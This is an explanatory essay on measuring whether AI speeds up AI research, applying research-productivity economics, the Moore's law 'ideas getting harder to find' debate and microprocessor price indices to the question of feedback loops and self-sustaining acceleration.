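# Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development: evidence from research spending, computing power and efficiency data

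## How research productivity is measured, and how a speed-up from AI would show

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next models. To the extent that this works, it creates a feedback loop in which better AI increases the research effort that produces the next improvement. The strength of this loop matters a good deal for how fast AI will develop. Economists have long measured how much progress a given amount of research produces in crops, medicines, computer chips and whole economies, and their methods carry over to AI, though imperfectly.

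*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies also use AI in their own work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. But the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth in staff and computing power would have raised efficiency even if AI had contributed nothing. To show that AI was a cause, the data would have to separate its effect from theirs. The difficulty of telling which of several causes produced a gain, when all of them grew together, is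 called the attribution problem.

### Inputs, outputs and the residual

AI research takes people and computing power ("compute"). Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, and some of it now supplies AI labour by running models that do research work. Experiments take a large share of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Research effort is the quantity of people, experimental compute and AI labour that goes into finding improvements. It excludes training compute, which is used to produce a model rather than to find better methods.

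The main measure of AI research output is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the same test score takes a third of the compute it took last year, efficiency has tripled. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, and a model's capability should roughly follow it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability itself, using a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In older industries, the output might be the number of transistors on a chip or a quality-adjusted price index, which records a price fall when a product improves but its price stays the same.

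Nobody observes efficiency directly, so researchers usually calculate it with a method from the economist Robert Solow's growth accounting. They assume that capability is efficiency times training compute, C = A · T, then measure C and T and calculate A as C/T. Any growth in capability that isn't explained by compute is therefore counted as growth in A. Economists call this remainder a residual and by convention credit it to better technology, although it would also include the effects of better data or unrecorded compute.

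Estimates of a residual can depend heavily on the other data used to calculate it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an example from outside AI, comparing two estimates of China's total factor productivity, which is the residual for a whole economy. In one estimate, it grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. The other uses a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978 and shows almost no growth. Software efficiency is also a residual, and it is harder to measure because an improvement can save a lot of compute in large training runs and hardly any in small ones.

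### The research production function

Most of the measurement work rests on one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Leaving out a constant of proportionality, it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is efficiency, $\dot A$ is its increase per unit of time, and R is research effort, so the left side is the growth rate of efficiency. Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

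The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort raises current growth. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. If λ is below 1, some of the new effort is lost because teams duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones are used up. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given research effort by 29%. In principle β could be zero, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, where a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever. It could also be negative, if discoveries make later ones easier.

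Now suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and $R^{\lambda}$ has to rise exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Writing g for a growth rate, this means $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, or

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. This measure is useful because it can be calculated from two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately.

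Research productivity is different from r. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as the growth rate of the output divided by research effort. If effort keeps rising while growth stays steady, research productivity falls, whatever the value of r. They find that in the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed by less than a factor of two, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The pattern is the same for chips, where doubling density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity normally falls in a technology that grows steadily, so a fall alone is not evidence that AI isn't helping.

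The formula r = g_A/g_R is exact in steady growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works reasonably well when effort rises throughout and λ is large, but that it can mislead when λ is small. It is most reliable when nothing is speeding up, which limits its use for detecting a speed-up from AI. The alternative is to fit the whole equation to the history of A and R, which takes at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. Even then, Erdil and colleagues report, it often happens that no measure of research effort improves the fit over assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). This is probably because there are too few data, but a method that often fails to detect the effect of researchers will also have trouble detecting the effect of the AI they use.

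### Turning spending into effort

What outsiders can sometimes find out about a company's research is how much money goes into it. Turning money into a quantity of effort takes one more step, and there are two equivalent ways to do it:

$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i = g_{\text{spending}} - g_{\text{prices}}$$

The middle expression is the growth of each input (staff, experimental compute, inference compute for research) weighted by its share S of spending. The right-hand expression is the growth of total spending minus the growth of input prices. Weighting by spending shares assumes that the company spends its money well, buying each input up to the point where the last dollar spent on chips yields as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If the company has misjudged, the shares still reflect what it believed the elasticities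 to be.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This works well enough when most of the spending goes to people. In AI, much of it buys compute, whose price falls quickly while wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index fits this mix of spending.

The choice of index can change the answer by a lot. Suppose a hypothetical company spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on compute. In one year it doubles its staff and triples its compute, while wages rise by 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper. Its spending rises about 2.1-fold and its research effort 2.6-fold. Adjusting spending for wages alone would put the rise in effort at only 1.9-fold. If efficiency tripled over that year, the proper index gives an r of about 1.1, and the wage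 index gives about 1.7. This is a large error for AI, since much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1.

Erdil and colleagues list several other decisions that matter. One is whether the effort behind better chess programs should include only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from almost nothing. Doubling spending may also less than double effort if the last person hired is less productive than the average colleague. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the companies spend on inference for research, which is the spending that buys AI labour.

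### Where the feedback hides

Let L stand for human research labour (a fuller version would include the chips that outside money buys), and let better technology add to effort:

$$R = L \cdot A^{\theta}$$

The exponent θ is the strength of the link from better AI back to research. At θ = 0 there is no loop. At θ = 1, a doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort that the same staff can muster. The growth of effort is now $g_L + \theta g_A$, and putting this into the steady-growth condition $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$ gives

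$$\lambda\,(g_L + \theta g_A) = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta - \lambda\theta}$$

Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth in the number of researchers gives the expression on the right, not r, because the result already includes the feedback.

Suppose that efficiency and headcount both triple every year, so that the measured return is exactly 1. This could happen with λ = β = 0.5 and θ = 0, where AI contributes nothing, or with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and θ = 1. In the second case, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, and AI makes up the difference; without this feedback loop, efficiency would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Both cases produce identical curves, so steady growth is compatible with a strong loop and with none. An analyst who takes the measured 1 as the pure return to research and then adds a feedback loop counts the loop twice.

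With the feedback included, the production function becomes $\dot A / A = L^{\lambda} A^{-(\beta - \lambda\theta)}$, in which β and θ occur only in the combination β − λθ. As long as θ stays constant, data on headcount and efficiency cannot separate them, however long or irregular the series. A change in θ could separate them if it showed in the trend, as it might if AI systems went from nearly useless to useful within a couple of years. A direct measure of total effort, including AI labour, could also separate them, since $\theta = (g_R - g_L)/g_A$, the growth in effort that people do not account for divided by the growth in efficiency.

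Chan and colleagues propose measures that companies could track, including the distribution of compute across research activities, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and the number of researchers. If AI is taking over research work, compute should shift towards internal inference, and spending should shift from salaries to compute. Headcount is harder to interpret. It might fall because fewer people can do the same work, but companies might also hire more people if they become more valuable while the remaining steps still require them. Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking compute efficiency, but warn that this measure cannot distinguish the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or scaling up training.

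The same algebra gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster although human labour and computing power do not grow. If L is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda\theta - \beta}$, which rises with A only if λθ exceeds β. Above that threshold growth is never steady, so the steady-growth formula no longer applies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the case in which AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips and effort rises in proportion to efficiency. That sets θ to 1, and the condition becomes r > 1. The paper notes two simplifications with opposite effects: leaving out the compute that experiments need makes the model too optimistic about growth, and holding the number of chips constant makes it too cautious. If r is below 1, research slows down even when AI has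 fully automated it, because ideas get harder to find faster than the additional AI labour can make up for.

### What a 20% gain would look like

To illustrate with numbers chosen for convenience, suppose that λ = β = 0.5 and that efficiency triples every year, which in steady growth means that research effort triples too. Suppose AI tools then give research effort a one-time boost of 20% on top of the existing trend.

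The growth rate rises by a factor of $1.2^{0.5}$, or about 1.095, which takes progress from 3.0-fold to about 3.3-fold a year. Growth then falls back towards the old rate, because efficiency is ahead of its old path and ideas get harder to find sooner. Near the old rate, the gap between the two growth rates closes at β times the natural logarithm of 3, about 0.55 a year, so it halves in about 15 months (slightly faster at the start). Efficiency rises 3.25-fold over the first full year, 3.14-fold over the second and 3.08-fold over the third. It ends up permanently 20% above the old path, which is a lead of two months when efficiency triples every year.

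Detecting this in real data would require distinguishing growth of 3.25-fold a year from 3.0-fold within about a year. The estimates of yearly efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending on the method and on what the estimate covers. Other exponents do not make the difference much easier to detect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values for software of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. With those values and the same tripling, the pace would start at only about 3.26-fold a year, though the gap would take nearly two years to halve.

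Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of the people who use them. People are only one input to research, so a 20% gain in total research effort requires a larger gain in their output. If staff account for a third of research spending, and a 1% rise in their output therefore raises total effort by about a third of a percent, their output has to rise by about 70% to raise total effort by 20%. Engineers can therefore truthfully report that AI has transformed their jobs even when the efficiency curve hardly changes.

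If the gain from AI kept growing, adding a further 20% to research effort every year on top of the tripling, efficiency growth would settle at 3.6-fold a year and stay there. The data should therefore be checked for growth in the uplift, which a single survey of how much faster people work, however careful, cannot measure.

### Four different claims

Much of the public argument about AI speeding up AI is about "recursive self-improvement", a phrase people use to mean different things. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected examples of its use. Some writers apply it to any feedback in which models help produce better models, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that improves itself without human help. Distinguishing four separate claims is clearer than using the phrase.

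| Claim | In the notation above | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to AI research | Part of R is AI labour | Records and surveys of who, or what, does the work |
| Progress is faster than it would have been without AI | R is larger than it would be without AI | Experiments that compare research with and without AI |
| Progress is accelerating | The growth rate of A rises over time | A break in the trend |
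| The acceleration sustains itself | λθ exceeds β | Estimates of λ, β and θ |

AI can contribute without making progress any faster. A company might use it to save on salaries, or AI might write a lot of code when progress is limited by compute for experiments. AI can also make progress faster than it would otherwise have been, even if the pace doesn't increase over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is simply the next step needed to keep up the current pace. For example, if λ = β = 0.5 again and staff triple every year with no feedback, efficiency also triples every year. If staff growth then slows to 1.7-fold a year while θ rises to 0.5, efficiency still triples every year once its growth rate has settled. The trend line is as straight as before, but without AI the same staff would achieve only a 1.7-fold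 gain each year.

Acceleration can occur without AI labour, since a wave of investment in chips and staff would also produce it. Even where AI is the cause, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training where results are easy to check, until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress. The exponents can change, so λθ can exceed β for a while and then fall below it again.

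Researchers disagree about whether λθ exceeds β for AI, or soon will. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use a calibration they call very rough to estimate that the current loop is below the threshold, and they think it is getting stronger.

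## Moore's law: research effort against transistor density

A computer chip is a piece of silicon containing many tiny electrical switches called transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip company Fairchild, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Today, Moore's law usually means that the number on a computer's central processor doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for more than four decades, so chips provide an unusually long and steady record of progress to compare with the research that produced it.

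The number of researchers in the United States had risen enormously without a matching rise in economic growth. Some growth theorists explained this by arguing that a larger economy has more products to improve, so the research going into each product, and what that research achieves, might not have changed. National totals can't show whether this is true, so Bloom and his co-authors studied individual products, including chips.

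### Counting transistors and researchers

Bloom et al. measure output as the percentage growth in transistors per chip, which they set at a constant 35% a year, continuously compounded, or one doubling every two years. Transistors can be counted directly, whereas total factor productivity is a residual and can behave strangely. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues give an example in their 2021 critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Between 1973 and 1982, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, while total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2%, though nobody thinks American technology got worse in those years.

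Bloom and his co-authors measure research input by adding up the research and development (R&D) budgets of key firms, including Intel, IBM and Nvidia, and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers. In their salary data, men with a four-year degree earned an average of $20,516 in 1976, so a million dollars of R&D in that year counts as about 49 "effective" researchers. An engineer paid three times the average wage counts as three effective researchers, and so does a machine that costs as much as that engineer.

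By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.7% a year. Transistor density grew at a constant rate over that period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

### Returns of about five

Dividing the growth of density (35) by the growth of research effort (6.7) gives returns to research, r, of about 5.2. Each doubling of research effort came with roughly five doublings of density.

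Setting λ to 1 expresses the same result as diminishing returns, with β equal to 1/5.2, or about 0.19. Each doubling of density then cuts the growth from a given research effort by about an eighth. The 18-fold fall in research productivity is the cumulative effect of more than 20 such doublings.

According to Bloom and his co-authors, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its economic growth. In chips, effort doubled about every ten years, so research productivity fell faster in chips than the 13-year figure implies for the economy. Yet r is far higher for chips. Even if the economy's productivity grew by 2% a year, its r would be under 0.4. Returns to research can be very high even when research productivity falls steeply, as long as the technology improves fast enough, so the 18-fold figure does not show that AI research must soon stall.

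The 5.2 is a ratio of growth rates, which Erdil's survey of estimation methods lists as the "naive" method, suited to rough estimates. The method requires a steady growth rate, and chips meet that condition. Guzey and colleagues find that transistor counts are the only output studied by Bloom and his co-authors that has grown exponentially. Crop yields, life expectancy and US total factor productivity have grown roughly linearly.

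### Who counts as a chip researcher

Matching research to the output it produced is harder than counting transistors. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include artificial light, which has a famous long-run price series, but gave up because they couldn't assemble data on the research behind it. Erdil and colleagues recount that work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had made light cheaper. Chips are among the cases where Bloom and his co-authors were most confident of the match, though it is still loose.

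The blog Nintil objects that Intel dominates the sample and that the other firms in it do quite different things. One is a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Broadcom is best known for communications chips. Analog Devices makes chips that handle continuous signals such as sound or temperature, where packing in more transistors is often not the aim. Intel's dominance is also a problem because the company was only three years old in 1971, and a young firm's research budget can grow very quickly from almost nothing even if the world's effort on chips grows far more slowly.

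Large technology firms do research on many things, and only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors. When Bloom and his co-authors use patents to exclude research on other subjects, the rise in research effort drops from 18-fold to 8-fold.

In a preliminary version from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen more than 75-fold, rather than 18-fold, and that research productivity had fallen by about 10% a year. The gap between the two estimates of effort shows how much freedom researchers have in building such a series, even when the same people study the same industry.

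Guzey and his co-authors adjust the 8-fold figure further, because semiconductors have many uses besides processors, including solar cells and sensors. If the number of uses that the firms work on has doubled, only half of the remaining effort goes toward density, and that effort has risen 4-fold. The table shows what each figure implies for r, with density growing at 35% a year and effort measured from 1971 to 2014.

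| Estimate of research effort | Rise in effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, draft of January 2017 | 75-fold | 10.0% | 3.5 |
| Bloom and colleagues, published, all R&D of key firms | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Bloom and colleagues, published, semiconductor R&D only | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Guzey and colleagues, hypothetical, less work on other uses | 4-fold | 3.2% | 11 |

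The estimates of the rise in effort differ by a factor of almost 20, but the values of r differ by only a factor of three, because r depends on the logarithm of the rise. All four values are well above 1. r would be 1 only if effort had grown as fast as density, by a factor of about three million over the period, and no plausible omission from the effort estimates could be large enough to make up the difference.

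Omissions can still shift r within the range. A sample of company budgets leaves out university research and may also miss suppliers and foreign competitors. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing research grew, not how big it was. If it also grew at 6.7% a year, r stays at 5.2. If it grew faster, the true r is lower, and if it grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

The critique by Guzey and his co-authors has two further steps, both more speculative. First, they suppose that the best engineers have moved to software, so that the typical chip researcher has dropped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. They infer from studies that followed mathematically gifted young people for decades that this drop would cut ideas per person by a factor of four, in which case effective effort didn't rise at all. Second, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice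 as hard to find an idea and get it into production, which would mean that effective effort halved.

Bloom and his co-authors had anticipated the point about talent. Less able people earn less, so a budget divided by a standard wage already counts them as less than one researcher each. Guzey and his co-authors answer that pay varies much less than ability. Their example is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said that even in high school he could design computers with half the usual number of chips. In 1976 he earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. This is a fair point about how companies pay engineers, but one anecdote can't establish a fourfold decline across an industry.

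The step about bureaucracy is different. If firms have become slower, each researcher achieves less and research productivity really has fallen, but not because ideas have become harder to find. This distinction matters for AI, where a company that triples its staff in a year may well become less efficient because of its size.

Taken literally, the last two steps also have odd implications. If effort stayed constant while density grew steadily, β is zero and r is infinite. If effort halved, β is negative, and a fixed number of chip researchers would have produced growth that accelerated indefinitely. Guzey and his co-authors themselves call it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant, and offer the exercise only to show how fragile the figure of 18 is. In a September 2021 reply included in the same essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really thinks the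 world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

Each of the critics' corrections raises the measured returns to chip research, so the exchange is not a reason to be more pessimistic about chips.

### Percentages or transistors

A separate objection is to how Bloom and his co-authors define an idea, which is as whatever adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show that ideas have become much easier to find. Guzey and his co-authors calculate that chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times faster in 2014 than in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors.

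Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment from an American economics think tank, makes the same complaint with less arithmetic. After 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The comment finds it odd to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as the very first doubling did. (Its 25-fold figure for researchers differs from the published 18.)

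Bloom and his co-authors concede that the definition is a convenience, and write in the paper that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" In their reply to Guzey, they add that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards.

For the question of feedback, fortunately, nobody has to choose. Multiplying both sides of the research production function by A turns percentage growth into the absolute increase:

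$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

With λ at 1 and β at about 0.2, percentage growth per researcher falls in proportion to $A^{-0.2}$, while the number of transistors added per researcher rises in proportion to $A^{0.8}$. Both results are correct, and both follow from a β between zero and one. Whether chip ideas "got harder to find" therefore depends mostly on what the phrase means. The two sides hardly disagree about the value of β when they use the same data.

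Guzey and his co-authors have a stronger objection to how the measure of output was chosen. In their section on medicine, Bloom and his co-authors count years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. If an analyst always picks the measure that happened to grow steadily, output is constant by construction and the estimate of research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. Bloom and his co-authors respond that the straight lines strengthen their case, since an industry that needs exponentially growing research for linear progress would need even more for exponential progress. That answers the charge that their conclusion is wrong, but it doesn't make the method any better at detecting a change in the pace of progress.

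### Density as a measure of progress

Chip buyers want fast, cheap computing that doesn't use too much electricity, and transistor density is only one way to provide it. The number of transistors on a chip is also an imperfect measure of density, because a manufacturer can raise it by making the chip bigger.

Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* describes the law in terms of cost, as a single manufacturing technology that has kept reducing the cost of making electronic circuits since the mid-1960s. Cost matters more directly to research than density does, because a laboratory with a fixed budget can run more calculations when each one gets cheaper. If cost per circuit fell more slowly than density rose, an r based on cost would be below 5.2. Prices need a separate method, which is described in the next section.

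The value of 5.2 also depends on measuring progress by density. Density rises with the inverse square of a transistor's width, so halving the width fits four transistors into the same area. An engineer who measured progress by width would find half the rate of improvement, 17.5% a year, and would calculate an r of 2.6 from the same research and chips. A large r for density therefore can't be compared directly with a small r for, say, the efficiency of language models.

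Multiplying r by θ, the exponent for how strongly better technology raises research effort, gives the same result whether progress is measured by density or by width. Measured by width, r is half as large, but θ is twice as large, because one doubling in width-based progress equals two doublings of density. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, λθ > β, is equivalent to rθ > 1, so it is also the same in either unit.

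### Why chips did not run away

Chips had an r of about 5 for over 40 years, yet transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year while the industry kept adding researchers. An r above 1 produces self-sustaining acceleration only where θ is 1, and for chips θ was far from 1. Engineers used computers to design the next generation of chips, but they also needed laboratories, factories and much of their own time, and denser processors didn't increase the supply of any of these.

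The data give some idea of how far chips were from the threshold. The effective researchers in Bloom's series are R&D spending divided by wages, and this leaves out the growing power of the computers that a given sum can buy. So 5.2 is the measured return with feedback already in it, λ/(β − λθ), and not the pure r. Taking the reciprocal gives

$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} - \theta = \frac{1}{5.2} \approx 0.19$$

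Whatever θ was, it was 0.19 below the threshold for density growth to speed up without additional researchers. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages at the same rate as density rises, θ is the share of the chip research budget spent on computing. If that share was 5%, the pure r was about 4.1 and the threshold was a share of 24%. If the share was 30%, the pure r was about 2.0 and the threshold was 49%.

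That is not an enormous distance, which suggests that a technology with returns as high as those for chips could begin to accelerate by itself well before machines do all of the research, if the shares measure elasticities correctly and the money can be usefully spent on computers. Whether this applies to AI depends on the value of r for AI, which may be very different from the value for chips.

A second loop runs through money, because better chips increase chip firms' sales, which fund their research. Some of the 18-fold rise in research effort was therefore probably a result of earlier progress in chips. If all of it was, the two loops together would have been exactly at the threshold, where growth stays at a constant rate without outside help. If the rise came instead from a growing world economy or from military contracts, the loops were weaker. The two trend lines look the same in both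 cases, so they don't distinguish between them.

These figures also could not have shown a modest gain from using computers in chip research. Suppose better design software had permanently raised every research team's effective effort by 20% at some point in those four decades. Bloom and his co-authors hold output growth at 35%, so the gain could appear only as fewer researchers. Research effort would have risen 18-fold instead of about 22-fold. Changing which patents count as semiconductor research makes a larger difference, moving the same figure from 18 to 8.

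## Microprocessor prices and the productivity revival of the 1990s

Economists can use chip prices to estimate productivity in chipmaking without counting researchers, but the estimate is only as good as the price index. Around 2010, microprocessors (the chips that do a computer's general-purpose calculating) were still improving quickly, but the official American price index for them made it look as if progress had nearly stopped.

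### Productivity from prices

Suppose a chipmaker pays the same as last year for labour, machines and materials, but sells equivalent chips at half the price and keeps the same profit margin. It must be getting twice as much output from each unit of input. Economists call this the dual method, because it uses prices where the usual method uses quantities:

$$g_{\text{productivity}} = \sum_i v_i\, g_{w_i} - g_p$$

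Here $g_p$ is the growth of the output price, $g_{w_i}$ is the growth of the price of input i, and $v_i$ is that input's share of costs. If input prices rise 2% a year and chip prices fall 30%, productivity grows about 32%.

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) uses this method because it needs relatively little data. It estimates that productivity in American chipmaking grew by 23% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 45% a year from 1996 to 1999. In the business economy outside computers and chips, productivity grew by less than 1% a year in both periods.

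A price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Economic trouble in Asia and Latin America probably weakened demand for chips in 1997 and 1998, so Oliner and Sichel checked the accounts of Intel, the largest chipmaker. Its profits rose from 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, which means shrinking margins don't explain the falling prices, at least at Intel.

Engineering data also show a speed-up. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel took an average of 2.9 years before 1994, and 1.9 years afterwards, to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which roughly halves the area of a component. Bloom and his co-authors hold the growth of transistor counts constant at 35% a year, so their series could not show this change.

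The acceleration was real, but economists couldn't settle its cause, even though it occurred in one of the best-measured technologies in the world. Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, attributes the shorter product cycle to stiffer competition among chipmakers, but he also says that no existing model of the chip market explains it.

### Two chips, two indices

Statisticians try to hold quality constant, as an invented example shows. A company sells chip A for $300 in its first year. In its second year, it launches chip B, which is twice as fast, at the same price.

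A matched-model index tracks the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. If the company cuts A from $300 to $150 when B arrives, the index correctly falls by 50%, because buyers now pay half as much for the same speed. If the company leaves A at $300, the index doesn't change, because B has no earlier price to compare with. If every later chip also keeps its launch price until it disappears, the index can stay flat indefinitely while chips double in speed every year.

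A hedonic index uses a regression across many chips to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes over time. Suppose a chip twice as fast is worth twice as much. If the statistician compares the prices of A and B when each was new, the estimated fall in the price of a given speed is 50%, whatever happens to A's price afterwards. If the statistician also includes A's second-year price of $300, with the same weight as B's, the estimated fall is only 29%. This understates the change, since few people would still pay $300 for A.

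### How the official index went flat

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used matched models for microprocessors in its Producer Price Index. This worked while Intel, the dominant manufacturer, cut the prices of old chips as new ones came out. Every desktop processor that Intel launched in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share fell to about 60% for chips launched from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for those launched from 2010 to 2012.

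Byrne and his co-authors built hedonic indices from Intel's list prices. They measured quality with SPEC scores, which come from standard tests that time a processor on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. Their preferred index uses only prices from each model's first year on sale. The table gives the average yearly fall in price on each measure.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
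|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (matched models) | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |

Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices stopped changing. Intel may have kept charging full price for old chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that the lists didn't show. According to one report, its rebates to the computer maker Dell totaled $4.3 billion from 2003 to 2007. Kenneth Flamm doubted the discount explanation because he found no significant break after 2006 in the relation between Intel's list prices and those in online shops. Byrne and colleagues reply that small buyers use those shops, so the prices there don't show what large customers pay. The preferred index leaves out the prices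 of older models, so it should be reliable under either explanation.

List prices also show, without a regression, that the official figure of 6% a year understated the fall in prices. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing. Because the new chips were better than the old ones, quality-adjusted prices must have fallen by more than 11% a year.

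Bureau of Labor Statistics economists Sawyer and So report in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018) that the official index fell 38% a year in 2000–2009 but only 4% a year in 2010–2014, and that this slowdown prompted a search for other methods. The Bureau introduced hedonic estimates for server chips with the July 2018 data (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018). By 2024, it was also using them for desktop and notebook chips and was adding a correction for statistical bias (*PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*, 2024).

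Such a switch can look like a change in the pace of technology. Jorgenson notes that when the Bureau introduced the matched-model index in 1997, it followed its long-standing policy and left the older figures unrevised. Those figures didn't hold quality constant, so they missed the rapid price falls of earlier years. An analyst who took the official series at face value would have found a sudden improvement in 1997 that came from the change of index.

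Hedonic methods also have difficulties. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) finds that microprocessor prices change mostly when one product replaces another, so adjusting for quality is especially important. The best hedonic method depends on the sample size.

### Which performance to count

The second row of the table also uses a hedonic regression, but it shows a sharp slowdown. The regression describes each chip by technical characteristics such as clock speed (the number of basic steps per second), memory and number of cores. After 2004, clock speeds stopped rising because the chips were getting too hot. Intel kept raising performance by putting several processing cores on each chip and improving their design. The regression didn't capture these gains, and its estimate of quality follows clock speed closely even though it includes six other characteristics.

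Performance growth slowed, though much less than the official index implied. SPEC scores rose by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

Even the preferred index may not be the right one for research. In the regressions for 2006 to 2013, a chip with 10% more performance sold for 22 to 31% more, depending on the year. The index therefore includes a premium for speed, which buyers of a single desktop computer were evidently willing to pay. A laboratory that can spread its work over many chips has less reason to pay it. For such a laboratory, performance rising 29% a year and list prices falling 11% a year make a given amount of computing about 31% cheaper each year. This figure is rough because the two rates cover slightly different periods, but it comes closer to measuring what a research budget can buy.

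The choice of price index has a large effect on the estimated returns to research, r. If we assume that research effort on chips grew at its long-run rate of 6.7% a year and ignore changes in input prices, the official index for 2009–2013 gives an r of about 0.9, and the preferred hedonic index gives about 8. Plain performance per dollar gives about 5.5, close to the 5.2 from transistor density.

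The annual figures also vary widely from year to year. The preferred index fell by 64% between 2010 and 2011 but by only 22% between 2012 and 2013. In the earlier illustration, a 20% gain in research effort initially made efficiency grow about a tenth faster, which is too small a change to detect in this series.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had been growing slowly since the early 1970s, although companies were spending billions of dollars on information technology (IT). In business outside farming, growth in output per hour then rose from 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.7% a year in the second half.

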